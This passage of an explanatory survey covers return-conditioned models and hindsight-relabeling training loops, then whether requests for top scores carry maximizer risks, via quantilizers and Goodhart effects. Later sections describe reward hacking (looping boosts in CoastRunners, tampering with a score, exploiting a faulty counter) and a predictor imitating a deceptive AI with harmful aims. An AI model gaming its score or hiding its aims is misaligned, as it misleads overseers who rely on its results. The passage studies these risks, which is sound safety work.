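Maia-3 receives the ratings at its input, so all eight of its layers can respond to them. In the version Litman studied, each layer has 16 attention heads, which move information between squares. Litman switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the average depth at which attention affects that move's score.

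For example, suppose only two heads matter. Switching off one in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6, and switching off one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2. The average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 2.75. If a higher rating raises the second head's effect to 0.6, the average becomes 3.5, even though the first head's effect is unchanged.

Litman found something similar in Maia-3 by looking at forks, here meaning moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. In the positions measured, the fork was the model's first choice at every rating, so the computation shifted even though the move stayed the same. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500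 as at 700, and at 2500 they supplied 30 percent of the total. Litman concludes that at higher ratings the model probably relies more on specialized heads it already has, rather than using "wholly new circuits".

Greater depth doesn't by itself indicate better play, because the model's top-ranked blunders also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, even as they became less likely. In a set of chess puzzles, checkmates in three moves shifted no further than checkmates in one, and sacrifices shifted no further than the model's best other move in the same position. These results give no sign that a higher rating makes the network calculate further ahead, though depth measures that only indirectly.

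The Maia-2 and Maia-3 results are compatible. The Maia-2 study used probes, which show what information is available in the network, while the Maia-3 study switched off heads, which shows which parts of the network affect the move. A deep head with little effect at a rating of 700 might be computing something that the rest of the network ignores, or might not be computing it at all. Litman didn't train probes for chess concepts, so the Maia-3 results don't show whether a low rating leaves that network's knowledge intact.

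### How a return request switches behaviors

In a much smaller network, one can trace how a requested return turns particular behaviors on and off. For *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained a Decision Transformer with one layer and two attention heads on a grid game in which the player tries to reach a goal square while obstacles move at random. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with less for a slower route. Hitting a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the game, and surviving until time runs out earns 0. The network receives only the requested return and the current view.

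| Requested return | Obstacles | Goal | Walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Walks into them | Avoids it | Avoids them |
| 0 | Avoids them | Avoids it | Avoids them |
| 0.9 | Avoids them | Enters it | Avoids them |

Bloom found that different parts of the network produce different columns of this table. Disabling one head made the network walk into obstacles even when asked for 0.9, and disabling the other made it enter the goal from above even when asked for −1. The network detects walls directly from the view, so it avoids them whatever return is requested. This is why it never walks into a wall to get −1, although that would work as well as walking into an obstacle.

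The head that avoids obstacles changes what it attends to depending on the square ahead. When the square is empty, the head attends to the requested return, and a high return favors moving forward. When something is in the way, the head attends to the view instead, which lowers the score for moving forward. Low attention to the return can therefore be part of a sensible response to it, although in the larger models discussed in an earlier section, low attention accompanied poor control.

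The network roughly matched requested returns of −1, 0 and close to 1, but when asked for 0.3, it tended to earn about 0.8. Few recorded games had earned such low positive returns. Bloom had simplified the network to make it easier to analyze, and presents the results as a proof of concept.

### A model that estimates skill for itself

Karvonen trained Chess-GPT on the text of chess games without giving it the players' ratings. But knowing how strong the players are helps to predict their next move, so training encourages the network to estimate their skill. A linear probe on the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3 percent on an untrained network, so part of the signal is easy to read from the text. Karvonen also warns in his first post on the project,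 *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with skill.

The model's estimate of player skill seems to affect how well it plays. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network's score against the weakest Stockfish level fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The probe classified the players as weak in 99.4 percent of games with such openings. Chess-GPT learned to continue games in the style they began, so weak moves were a reasonable prediction.

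Karvonen then averaged the network's internal numbers separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. Adding a small multiple of this *skill vector* while the network played raised its score after random openings from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The smaller network's score rose from 15.7 to 31.3 percent.

In both networks, the vector restored about half of the lost performance. Carlini's puzzle test left open whether absurd earlier moves make a language model predict weaker play or lose track of the board. The recovery shows that in Chess-GPT, predicting weaker play accounts for a large part of the drop. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's second post, does not settle whether the rest comes from unfamiliar positions or from the crudeness of the vector.

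### Does a stronger push keep helping?

From the normal starting position, adding the skill vector raised the larger network's score only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, a gain of about 20 rating points, compared with about 230 after random openings. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 11.9 percent. So the vector can make the network much weaker or restore strength lost after a random opening, but it adds little to normal play. Karvonen thinks the training games may already be better than the network can play, which would leave little room for improvement.

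Making the vector larger doesn't get around this limit, because these scores are already the best that Karvonen found after trying vectors of different sizes at different layers. Vectors that are too small have no effect, and ones that are too large produce illegal moves and random characters. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that internal edits to a chess-playing transformer must become smaller as the input grows longer, or the output stops making sense. The skill vector points from typical weak games toward typical strong ones. Training doesn't determine what the network should do beyond those strong games, just as it doesn't determine what the network should do when the requested return is higher than any in the data.

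Maia-3's response to its rating input also levels off. For knight forks, raising the input from 700 to 1000 increased the average depth by 0.42 layers, while raising it from 2200 to 2500 added only 0.05. Litman did not test ratings above 2500, but the trend gives no reason to expect a large change at 3500.

Within the range of the training data, the skill or return setting seems mostly to select among abilities the network already has. A low setting can hide an ability that a small intervention recovers, so weak play is poor evidence of what a network can do. But no intervention made a network much stronger than it was at its best ordinary setting, and none of these studies tested a rating or return above those in the training data.

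## What happens when the model is retrained on its own results?

A fixed dataset limits how well a model can perform, whatever return the user requests. But a model that can act can collect new data and learn from it. The user asks for slightly more than the best results so far, lets the model act, records the return it obtained, retrains the model and repeats. In the training data, the obtained return replaces the requested one, so an episode that aimed for 10 coins and earned 5 becomes an example of how to earn 5. Researchers call this step *hindsight relabeling*.

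Suppose a model at the fork from the first section plays many new games with a request for 10 coins, retrains on those games alone, and repeats:

| Round | Goes right | Games ending with 10 coins | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 25% | 30% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 90% | 56% | 7.6 |
| 4 | 96% | 59% | 7.9 |

Games on the right-hand road end with 10 coins three times as often as games on the other road, so each round triples the odds of going right. The average approaches 8, the best possible, even though the request stays the same. A third road that nobody took would still have zero probability in every round. The loop relies on randomness in the model's choices and on the network's generalization to find new actions.

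### How upside-down reinforcement learning raises its commands

Srivastava and colleagues start with random episodes and keep a fixed number of the best ones in memory. After each round of training, they take a few episodes with the highest returns and calculate the mean M and standard deviation S of the returns. The next commands specify a return drawn at random between M and M + S, and a horizon equal to the average length of those episodes. If the best episodes average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20 and last 200 steps on average, the next commands specify 100 to 120 points in 200 steps. As better episodes replace worse ones in memory, M rises, and so do the commanded returns. When testing the model, the team asks only for M, a return the model can probably repeat.

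Srivastava and colleagues found that the rule for choosing commands matters a great deal, because commands that produce only familiar behavior can slow or stop learning. Schmidhuber had suggested that many such rules would work.

Researchers compared upside-down reinforcement learning with standard reinforcement learning methods on four tasks, with 20 runs each. All the methods solved a simulated moon landing, where upside-down reinforcement learning did about as well as a neural-network version of Q-learning and worse than A2C, which combines value estimates with direct changes to the policy. Upside-down reinforcement learning clearly beat both on a task from the video game Doom. It also beat two of three competitors at controlling a simulated swimmer and matched the third. It took much longer than the other methods to learn to balance a double pendulum, and some runs failed to solve that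 task within 5 million steps.

The team then moved all the rewards to the end of each episode. The standard methods became unstable, became very slow or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance and improved on the pendulum task.

### Online Decision Transformer

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) added a similar loop to a model pretrained on recorded data. After each episode the model plays, the program relabels it with the return it obtained, stores it in place of the oldest episode in memory, and makes 300 training updates. The model samples its actions from a learned distribution, and a constraint keeps that distribution from becoming too narrow. A version that chose a single action at each step instead of sampling became unstable.

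Zheng and colleagues kept the request fixed at twice an expert's return. A rising request, set at a chosen percentile of the returns in memory, did worse. This doesn't show that the rule used by Srivastava and colleagues would also do worse, because M + S can exceed the best return in memory, which a percentile never can.

After 200,000 steps of practice, the Online Decision Transformer's scores on eight locomotion datasets had risen by 49.7 points in total, compared with 5.6 for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). IQL had started higher, so the final averages were almost equal, at 75.6 for the Online Decision Transformer and 74.7 for IQL. More than half of the Online Decision Transformer's gain came from the Hopper medium data, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. On HalfCheetah medium it stayed at about 42, while a reinforcement learning program that started from scratch reached 55.7 in the same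 number of steps.

Retraining also weakened the effect of the request. Before it, the return on Hopper rose with the request up to about 0.85 on Zheng and colleagues' scale. Afterward, it leveled off at about 0.1. They suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy, which would perform about equally well whatever the user requested. Srivastava and colleagues' moon-landing model still followed a wide range of commands after training, but some of their other models no longer produced very low returns on request.

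### When imitation becomes a policy gradient

Russo proves that, under one condition, repeated success conditioning is the same as a standard reinforcement learning method. *Policy gradient* methods change a network's weights in the direction that increases the average reward fastest. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, estimates this direction by running episodes and raising the probability of each action taken in proportion to the episode's reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the failed episodes have no effect, and REINFORCE makes the actions from successful episodes more likely, just as training a model to imitate those episodes does.

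Write ρ for the policy's success rate and ℓ for the loss from imitating its successful episodes. At the policy that produced the episodes,

**−∇ℓ = ∇ρ / ρ.**

The left side is the direction that reduces the imitation loss fastest, and ∇ρ is the direction that REINFORCE follows. They differ only in scale, because imitation averages over the successful episodes while REINFORCE averages over all episodes.

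The fork can be used to check this. Let p be the probability of going right, and count 10 coins as a success.

- The success rate is 0.2 + 0.4p, so it rises by 0.4 per unit of p.
- Half of the successful games in the record went right, so −ℓ = 0.5 log p + 0.5 log(1 − p). At p = 0.25, its slope is 0.5/0.25 − 0.5/0.75 = 1.33.
- The success rate at p = 0.25 is 0.3, and 0.4/0.3 is also 1.33.

The match holds only for the first update. If the model keeps training on the same games, it stops at p = 0.5, where the slope of the imitation loss is zero, although going right more often would still raise the success rate. To improve further, it must play new games. At p = 0.5, three quarters of the successes in those games are on the right-hand road, so the next target is 0.75.

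A loop that collects new episodes after every update is therefore REINFORCE. If the loop makes many updates on each batch, the model instead moves toward the success-conditioned version of the policy that produced the batch, as in the table at the start of this section.

Reusing a batch saves effort when episodes are hard to collect. A policy gradient method has to correct for data produced by an older policy, usually with *importance weights*, which divide an action's new probability by its old one. Success conditioning needs no such correction, because its target is defined by the older policy's successes. However, Russo warns that the method does not force the model to explore, so progress could stop if the policy settles on poor actions too early.

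### How chance can undo the progress

Russo's result concerns a model that pursues one kind of success, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning trains one model to follow many commands and also uses the episodes from each command as examples for the others. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) that this sharing can keep repeated retraining from approaching the best policy, even with unlimited data. It can also make a good policy worse.

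In their example, action A leads to outcome A 60 percent of the time and to outcome B otherwise, while action B does the reverse. The user asks for each outcome half the time. The best policy always chooses the action that matches the requested outcome and succeeds 60 percent of the time.

Suppose the model starts with this policy and retrains on its own results. It has used both actions equally often, so of the episodes that ended in outcome A, 60 percent used action A and 40 percent used action B. When asked for A, the retrained model chooses action A only 60 percent of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent, barely better than the 50 percent it would get by guessing, and stays there in further rounds.

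Hindsight relabeling causes the problem because it discards the original request. When the model is asked for B but gets A by accident, relabeling turns the episode into an example of how to get A. If the user only ever asked for A, a model that began by choosing both actions equally often would choose action A 60, 69 and 77 percent of the time after rounds one, two and three, and would approach 100 percent with more rounds. This is why the loop at the fork keeps improving.

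The proof applies whenever two requests call for different actions one step before the end and every action has some chance of satisfying either request. It leaves out the memory of best episodes that Srivastava and colleagues use. This memory narrows the range of commands and may reduce the problem. They suggest that a model can often recover from an unlucky step by reacting to the state it reaches.

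The loop comes close to the best policy when chance plays only a small part. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves this for unlimited rounds in two special cases, one of them where only one policy is best. It also gives a more general proof for a version that mixes a little random choice into every new policy. That version closely resembles the Online Decision Transformer, whose convergence Zheng and colleagues had left as an open question. The proofs assume a finite environment and exact learning. In environments with more chance, an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities can make the success rate jump.

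### Why very high requests can stall the loop

The loop can also fail without any randomness if the first data are poor. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) gives an example with one decision, where the action a is a number between −1 and 1. The reward is (a + 1)² if a is at most 0 and 1 − 2a otherwise, so the best action is 0, which earns 1. All the recorded actions are close to −1 or 1. An action of −0.9 earns 0.01, and 0.9 earns −0.8.

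A return-conditioned model learns how the action changes with the return, but improvement depends on the reverse relationship. A return of 1 is far from anything in these data, and the action the model produces when asked for it may earn little and give no information about where the peak is. A learned value function can capture the rise in reward as the action moves inward from either end. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the Online Decision Transformer found the peak only after they added updates based on a value function.

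They also extended the bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues described earlier, which divides by the share of episodes that reach the target. Under their assumptions, when possible returns are discrete and the request exceeds the best recorded return, one over that share probably grows at least as fast as the square of the request. The bound therefore allows a larger shortfall but doesn't prove that one occurs, and Zheng and colleagues got good results when they requested twice an expert's return. Their data came from partly trained programs, though, while the failures Yan and colleagues found were worst with random data.

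The table gives average scores after practice for four simulated robots. The added updates come from TD3, a reinforcement learning method that shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimated values.

| Initial data | Online Decision Transformer | With TD3 updates added | TD3 updates only during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Medium-replay | 71.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
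| Random | 17.6 | 66.3 | 69.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the value-based updates, since the model did almost as well without any imitation during practice. But TD3 alone often collapsed on the harder robot-hand tasks, where the combination was more stable. Yan and colleagues also tried raising the request slowly, but this did not solve the problem.

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) removed imitation from the practice stage. It found that hindsight relabeling, which the Online Decision Transformer needs, breaks methods that use importance weights. Suppose a model asked for 100 points chooses an action with probability 0.5, and the episode earns 40. After relabeling, the method instead uses the probability the old model would have given that action if asked for 40. If that probability was 0.01, a small change to it in the new model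 can multiply the weight several times. With relabeling, the Hopper model improved briefly and then collapsed, and a robot hand never learned to open a door.

Luo and Zhu therefore keep the original request and use GRPO, a policy gradient method from language-model training. Their version makes several short attempts from the same state, then raises the probability of actions in attempts that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. It outperformed earlier online versions of the Decision Transformer on several benchmarks. It usually requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, though they also built a version that uses a Q-function instead.

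### Practice on real robots

The robot model π\*0.6, by Amin and colleagues, still has a request in its input, and uses a value network to judge each action. After a batch of attempts, people mark each one as a success or a failure. The value network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete, and gives failures a very low value. If an action leads to enough improvement over this prediction, the program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input for that example; otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". Corrections by a human operator are always labeled positive.

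The user always asks for a positive advantage, but what counts as positive changes because the value network is also retrained on the new attempts. As the robot improves, an action has to be better to exceed the value network's prediction, so the program doesn't have to raise a numerical target the way upside-down reinforcement learning does. Each round restarts training from the original pretrained model with all the data collected for the task, which the team found useful for preventing drift.

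| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more items per hour, over 90% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

Output on the box task fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

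Amin and colleagues also tested PPO (a policy gradient method) and advantage-weighted imitation on the same data for the T-shirts and shorts task. Both completed far fewer items per hour. Much of the data came from older policies, so the team had to limit PPO to small changes to keep it stable. This supports Russo's point about reusing old data, although the comparison covers only one task. The system still needs people to judge the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes take over to correct the robot. It relies on those corrections and on randomness in the robot's actions for exploration.

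### Language models trained on their own answers

Developers often have a language model write several answers to each question, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the model to imitate them. Russo treats this as success conditioning, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action. His examples include STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning when it led to a correct answer, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used this step to stabilize reinforcement learning. Because the model trains only on successful answers, it learns to respond as if every question came with a request for a correct answer, and the input needs no label for success.

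Text generation is deterministic in the sense described earlier, so a model that exactly imitated the correct answers to a question would always answer it correctly, however rare those answers were. In practice, one round of retraining achieves less, because the model is trained on a limited number of correct answers and then has to handle new questions. A question that the model never answers correctly provides no examples. Even with a 1 percent success rate, 100 attempts would produce no correct answer about 37 percent of the time.

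Russo's lemma implies that this kind of fine-tuning differs from REINFORCE mainly in how often the model generates new answers. If the model generates new answers after every update, the two methods make the same updates up to scale. If it trains for many updates on a stored batch, it moves toward the success-conditioned version of the model that generated the batch.

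## Does a request for top performance carry the risks of a maximizer?

A *maximizer* looks for whatever behavior earns the highest score. This becomes dangerous when the score leaves out something people want. For example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that circling through the same boost earned more points than finishing the race. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more worrying example of a program that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

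An imperfect score overrates some behaviors, and the more behaviors a program compares, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one is overrated. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A conditioned imitator gets high scores by repeating what its demonstrators did. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, sees this as a safety advantage. Suppose the demonstrators never knocked over a vase, and the score ignores vases. A maximizer will knock one over if it is in the way, but an exact imitator won't, whatever score the user requests, because the Bayes formula gives zero probability to anything no demonstrator did. A commenter replied that real imitators make small errors. Once a robot drifts closer to the vase than any demonstrator went, its training data no longer cover its situation.

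### Five kinds of request

How much of this advantage remains depends on the request.

| Request | What an exact model does | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed return found in the data | Repeats behavior that earned that amount | Satisficer |
| The top fraction of recorded returns | Repeats a random choice among the best episodes | Quantilizer |
| Any recorded return, with exponentially more weight on high ones | Strongly favors the highest returns | Maximizer with a penalty for leaving the data |
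| A return above all the data | Undefined | None of these |
| Rising requests, with retraining | Moves further from the original data each round | Maximizer, after enough rounds |

A *satisficer* seeks a score that is good enough. A model asked for 5 coins at the fork has no reason to try for 10. The usual objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a good enough score. An exact imitator would build one only if some demonstrators had done so and then reached the target.

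The exponential version favors high returns much more strongly. Marks shows that it gives the same policy as reward training with a KL penalty, which subtracts points for moving away from the original model. If each episode is weighted by the exponential of its return, an episode that scores 10 points more than the rest becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to them. If such episodes originally occurred once in 10,000, they would now occur 69 percent of the time. Choosing at random from the top 5 percent would raise their frequency to at most 0.2 percent.

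### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to a maximizer. It starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks these actions by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probability in the base distribution. With q = 1 it is an imitator, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in the base distribution.

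The guarantee takes one line to derive. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a. The quantilizer drops everything below the cutoff and divides what remains by q, so no action's probability can exceed D(a)/q. Adding up the bad actions gives

**P(bad outcome) ≤ P(bad outcome under the base distribution) / q.**

With q = 0.01, a bad outcome is at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the base distribution produces it once in 100,000 tries, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 1,000. A maximizer would produce that outcome every time if it had the highest score. Expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 100, as long as the measure of harm is never negative.

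Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and demonstrators lose k on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. Here is an example with k = 0.1:

| Share imitated | Average score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
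|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Top 10% | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Top 1% | 18 | 10 | 8 |

Being more selective helps at first, but eventually adds more in possible hidden losses than it gains in score. An agent that picks the single best action on a weighted sum of score and similarity to the data lacks the quantilizer's guarantee, because it can choose an action that people almost never take. The quantilizer also loses its guarantee if the hidden part can include unlimited gains, because large gains elsewhere in the data could then offset large losses in the top fraction. Only plain imitation would keep a guarantee in that case.

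### When does a conditioned model qualify?

The bound holds for any condition met by a fraction q of episodes, including an exact return. One commenter on Marks's post worried that tampering with the score could be the most reliable way to hit an exact target. Suppose players tamper with the score in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, always setting it to 10, and 1 percent of all episodes end with a score of 10. A model asked for 10 would then tamper in 1 percent of its episodes, which is 100 times the original rate and the most the bound allows.

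For a request outside the range of the data, q is zero and the bound is infinite, so the guarantee fails for the same requests as the Bayes formula. Even for requests within that range, the guarantee applies only to a model that has learned the probabilities exactly.

Chance causes a less obvious failure. Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* points out that conditioning on a return above a threshold gives a true quantilizer only when the agent controls the whole episode. For example, delivery drivers might find a clear road half the time and always arrive on time when they do. In the other half, they hit a traffic jam, where 1 percent drive on the sidewalk and arrive on time, and the rest arrive late. On-time deliveries would then make up 50.5 percent of the record, so a quantilizer could at most double the rate of sidewalk driving.

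A model asked to arrive on time drives on the sidewalk in every jam, because every recorded driver who escaped a jam drove on the sidewalk. It therefore does this on half of all trips, up from 0.5 percent in the recorded data. The bound fails here because it assumed that the model could also choose the clear roads. The separate limit for each state given earlier, 1/V(s), still holds, and it is 100 in a jam.

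Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. Choosing from the top 1 percent at each of three decisions can make a particular sequence a million times more likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the quantilizer's weaknesses. Conditioning on the return of a whole episode avoids this multiplication if the environment adds no randomness. A language model writing a single answer meets this condition, but one that browses websites or runs programs doesn't control the results it gets back.

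These problems may be why someone replying in the comments on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem. When scores are recorded and there is only one decision to make, training a quantilizer is just percentile behavior cloning.

### A test with flawed scores

Carey tested that simple form on three games where the score was a poor guide to the real goal. Carey gave the programs the score but judged them by the goal.

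| Game | Score given to the program | How a score-maximizing program gamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers, trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximizing programs at the real goal in all three games. They beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where imitating the top 1 percent helped substantially. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee.

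So the experiment supports staying close to the demonstrations much more clearly than it supports selecting the best of them. Selection also leaves fewer examples to learn from, and the Video Pinball dataset had only 380 episodes to begin with.

### Does retraining lose the protection?

An imitator of human data can't do much better than the best humans. Marks therefore considers retraining it on its own episodes, as the Online Decision Transformer does, while asking it for a return at a fixed percentile of those in memory. Marks hopes that bad new behavior would spread slowly enough for people to notice it and give negative feedback.

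A commenter objected that one example could be enough. If returns had always been around 100 and a faulty counter then gave 10,000, a model that understood its environment might conclude that much higher returns were possible and change its behavior at once.

Marks replied that this misdescribes the training. The model learns to imitate past episodes that had a given return, and it doesn't search for ways to reach that return. With 10,000 episodes in memory and a request for the top 5 percent, only one of the 500 matching episodes would use the fault. A model that always used it would predict the other 499 badly. The commenter answered that "probably" is a weak safety property, since a real network might generalize differently from the one example.

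For an exact learner, Marks is right about the first update, but the protection doesn't last long. The table shows how often the model would exploit the fault, assuming that doing so always gives the highest return and that each round replaces all the model-generated episodes in memory. It also shows the results under Marks's suggestion of always keeping half the memory for human data.

| Round | Only the model's own episodes | Half human data |
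|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Each round can multiply the rate by up to 20, or by 10 with the human data, so the behavior is rare for two rounds and then becomes dominant. Keeping the human data slows this down but doesn't stop it, because the percentile rises with the exploited scores. To stop it, someone would have to catch the problem early or correct the score. Updating after every batch makes the process even more like ordinary reward training, given its link with REINFORCE.

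The Online Decision Transformer wasn't a quantilizer in the first place, because its fixed request was probably above anything in its data.

Marks raises several other doubts. Good and bad behavior may differ by only a few actions, so an imitator could slip from one to the other. A network may imitate people by planning a few steps ahead in a model of the world, and a small change in that planning could lead to behavior that looks strange to us. A network could also learn goals of its own and copy its demonstrators only while doing so serves those goals. Marks proposes testing how fast retrained models discover cheats, such as a known bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points.

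### Does power grow faster than danger?

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that quantilizing adds danger as fast as it adds power. A random good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, and stricter selection makes both more likely. Selection can also take a lot of computing power. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers is equivalent to halving the pool of candidates only about ten times, and Jermyn suggests that a bigger model might be a better use of the computing power.

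One reply was that quantilizers don't need to be safer than the model they start from, only safer than a maximizer that can do the same task. Another is that multiplying the chances of good and bad plans equally can still be worthwhile. If a brilliant plan occurs once in 1,000 tries and a disastrous one once in a million, taking the top 0.1 percent could make the brilliant plan almost certain while keeping the chance of the disastrous one at or below 0.1 percent. This works only if it takes less selection to make success likely than to make disaster likely. Jermyn doubts that useful limits on the harm can be found. In this example, if the disaster were as common as the brilliant plan, the upper limit on its probability would be 100 percent.

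The argument about needing to draw many answers applies less to return-conditioned models, which learn to produce high-scoring behavior directly. But their training data must already contain enough examples of that behavior.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes choosing q from evidence about how reliable the score is. If the score's average error under the base distribution is at most k, its average error after selection is at most k/q. The designer can then pick the q with the best guaranteed value. In the table with k = 0.1, the top 10 percent has a higher guaranteed value than the top 1 percent. A more accurate score would justify stricter selection. With Gillen's own measure of reliability, the best policy sometimes also drops the very highest-scoring options because their estimates are too uncertain.

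This makes the tradeoff explicit, but it depends on an upper limit on how often typical examples are harmful, which is hard to establish for rare disasters. Suppose a test on 1,000 typical examples finds no harmful ones. The true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, so up to 30 percent of the top 1 percent could be harmful. A commenter argues that developers will always be tempted to select a little more strictly than the rule allows, and Gillen accepts that the limit on capability creates this temptation.

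### When errors have heavy tails

Requests for extreme scores can fail even if the errors in the score are unrelated to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as true value plus an independent error. In their model, the effect of raising the required score on the average true value depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

With *light-tailed* errors, which become rare very fast as they get larger, very high scores must come partly from high true value. If true value has no upper limit, its average rises without limit as the selected scores rise. With *heavy-tailed* errors, extreme errors are common enough to explain almost all of the highest scores. If true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors, its average falls back to what it was without selection.

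As a simplified case, suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader scores most answers correctly but adds 20 points to one in 1,000 at random.

| Required score | Answers that qualify | Qualifying answers with the error | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.9 |
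| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.1 |

Here every misgraded answer meets the required score, so the error becomes as common as the quantilizer bound permits. A grader whose largest mistake is 20 points isn't strictly heavy-tailed, and requiring a score far above 20 would select for quality again. That wouldn't happen with a true heavy tail, because there would always be larger mistakes. The same shift away from selecting for quality occurred among the 100 slot machines, where a very high threshold favored volatile payouts.

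Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, but it means only that selection achieves nothing. For selection to cause harm, the errors would have to be linked to bad behavior, which their assumption of independence rules out. That assumption is doubtful in practice. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), an earlier post on the same work, gives the example of a human judge who is reliable on ordinary proposals but helpless against extremely skilled manipulation.

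Even when errors and true value both have light tails, selecting for extreme scores can fail to raise true value much if the errors depend on true value. Suppose the errors follow a wider bell curve than true value does, but occur only when true value is between −1 and 1. Nearly all extreme scores then come from that range, so their average true value can't rise much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models, networks trained to score answers the way people would. One reward model's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked close to a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores on random text were ambiguous. The two reward models were small and medium-sized, and later ones may have different errors.

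### Conditioning or reward training?

Developers often train language models to maximize a reward model's score, minus a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If a model produces an answer with a mistaken score of 1,000 one time in 100, its average score rises by about 10 while the other 99 answers stay the same. If the mistaken scores are even more extreme, the model can produce those answers so rarely that the penalty shrinks toward zero.

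Success conditioning is limited instead by the chi-squared distance, which grows much faster when a policy favors rare actions, as Russo's √δ result showed. In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of its authors reports a result by Laidlaw and colleagues that a chi-squared limit does bound the gap between proxy and true reward if the two are correlated enough under the original policy. The commenter adds that such a limit is useful mainly when the original policy is already capable.

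This is a reason to prefer conditioning only for moderate requests, because conditioning on extreme scores is vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors, just as reward training is. Another comment under the same post cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where the true score rose and fell at about the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under selection of the best answers. Russo's guarantee doesn't remove this risk either, because if a grader accepts convincing wrong answers, success conditioning makes them more common.

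Some researchers interested in the safety of conditioning would give up its main advantage by allowing requests for rewards higher than any in training, for which no bound exists. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* describes software for putting a numerical reward in a language model's input. One possible benefit it lists is that users could ask for a reward of 2 when the highest in training was 1.

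### What if the predicted author is an AI?

Users can ask a language model trained to predict text for excellent work by describing an excellent author. Jermyn warned that strict selection might find a deceptive AI posing as a capable human biologist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023), which Jermyn co-wrote, develops this concern. If the requested work is beyond human ability, a good predictor may treat an AI as the probable author and predict what that AI would write. If the predicted AI has harmful aims, the text could serve them.

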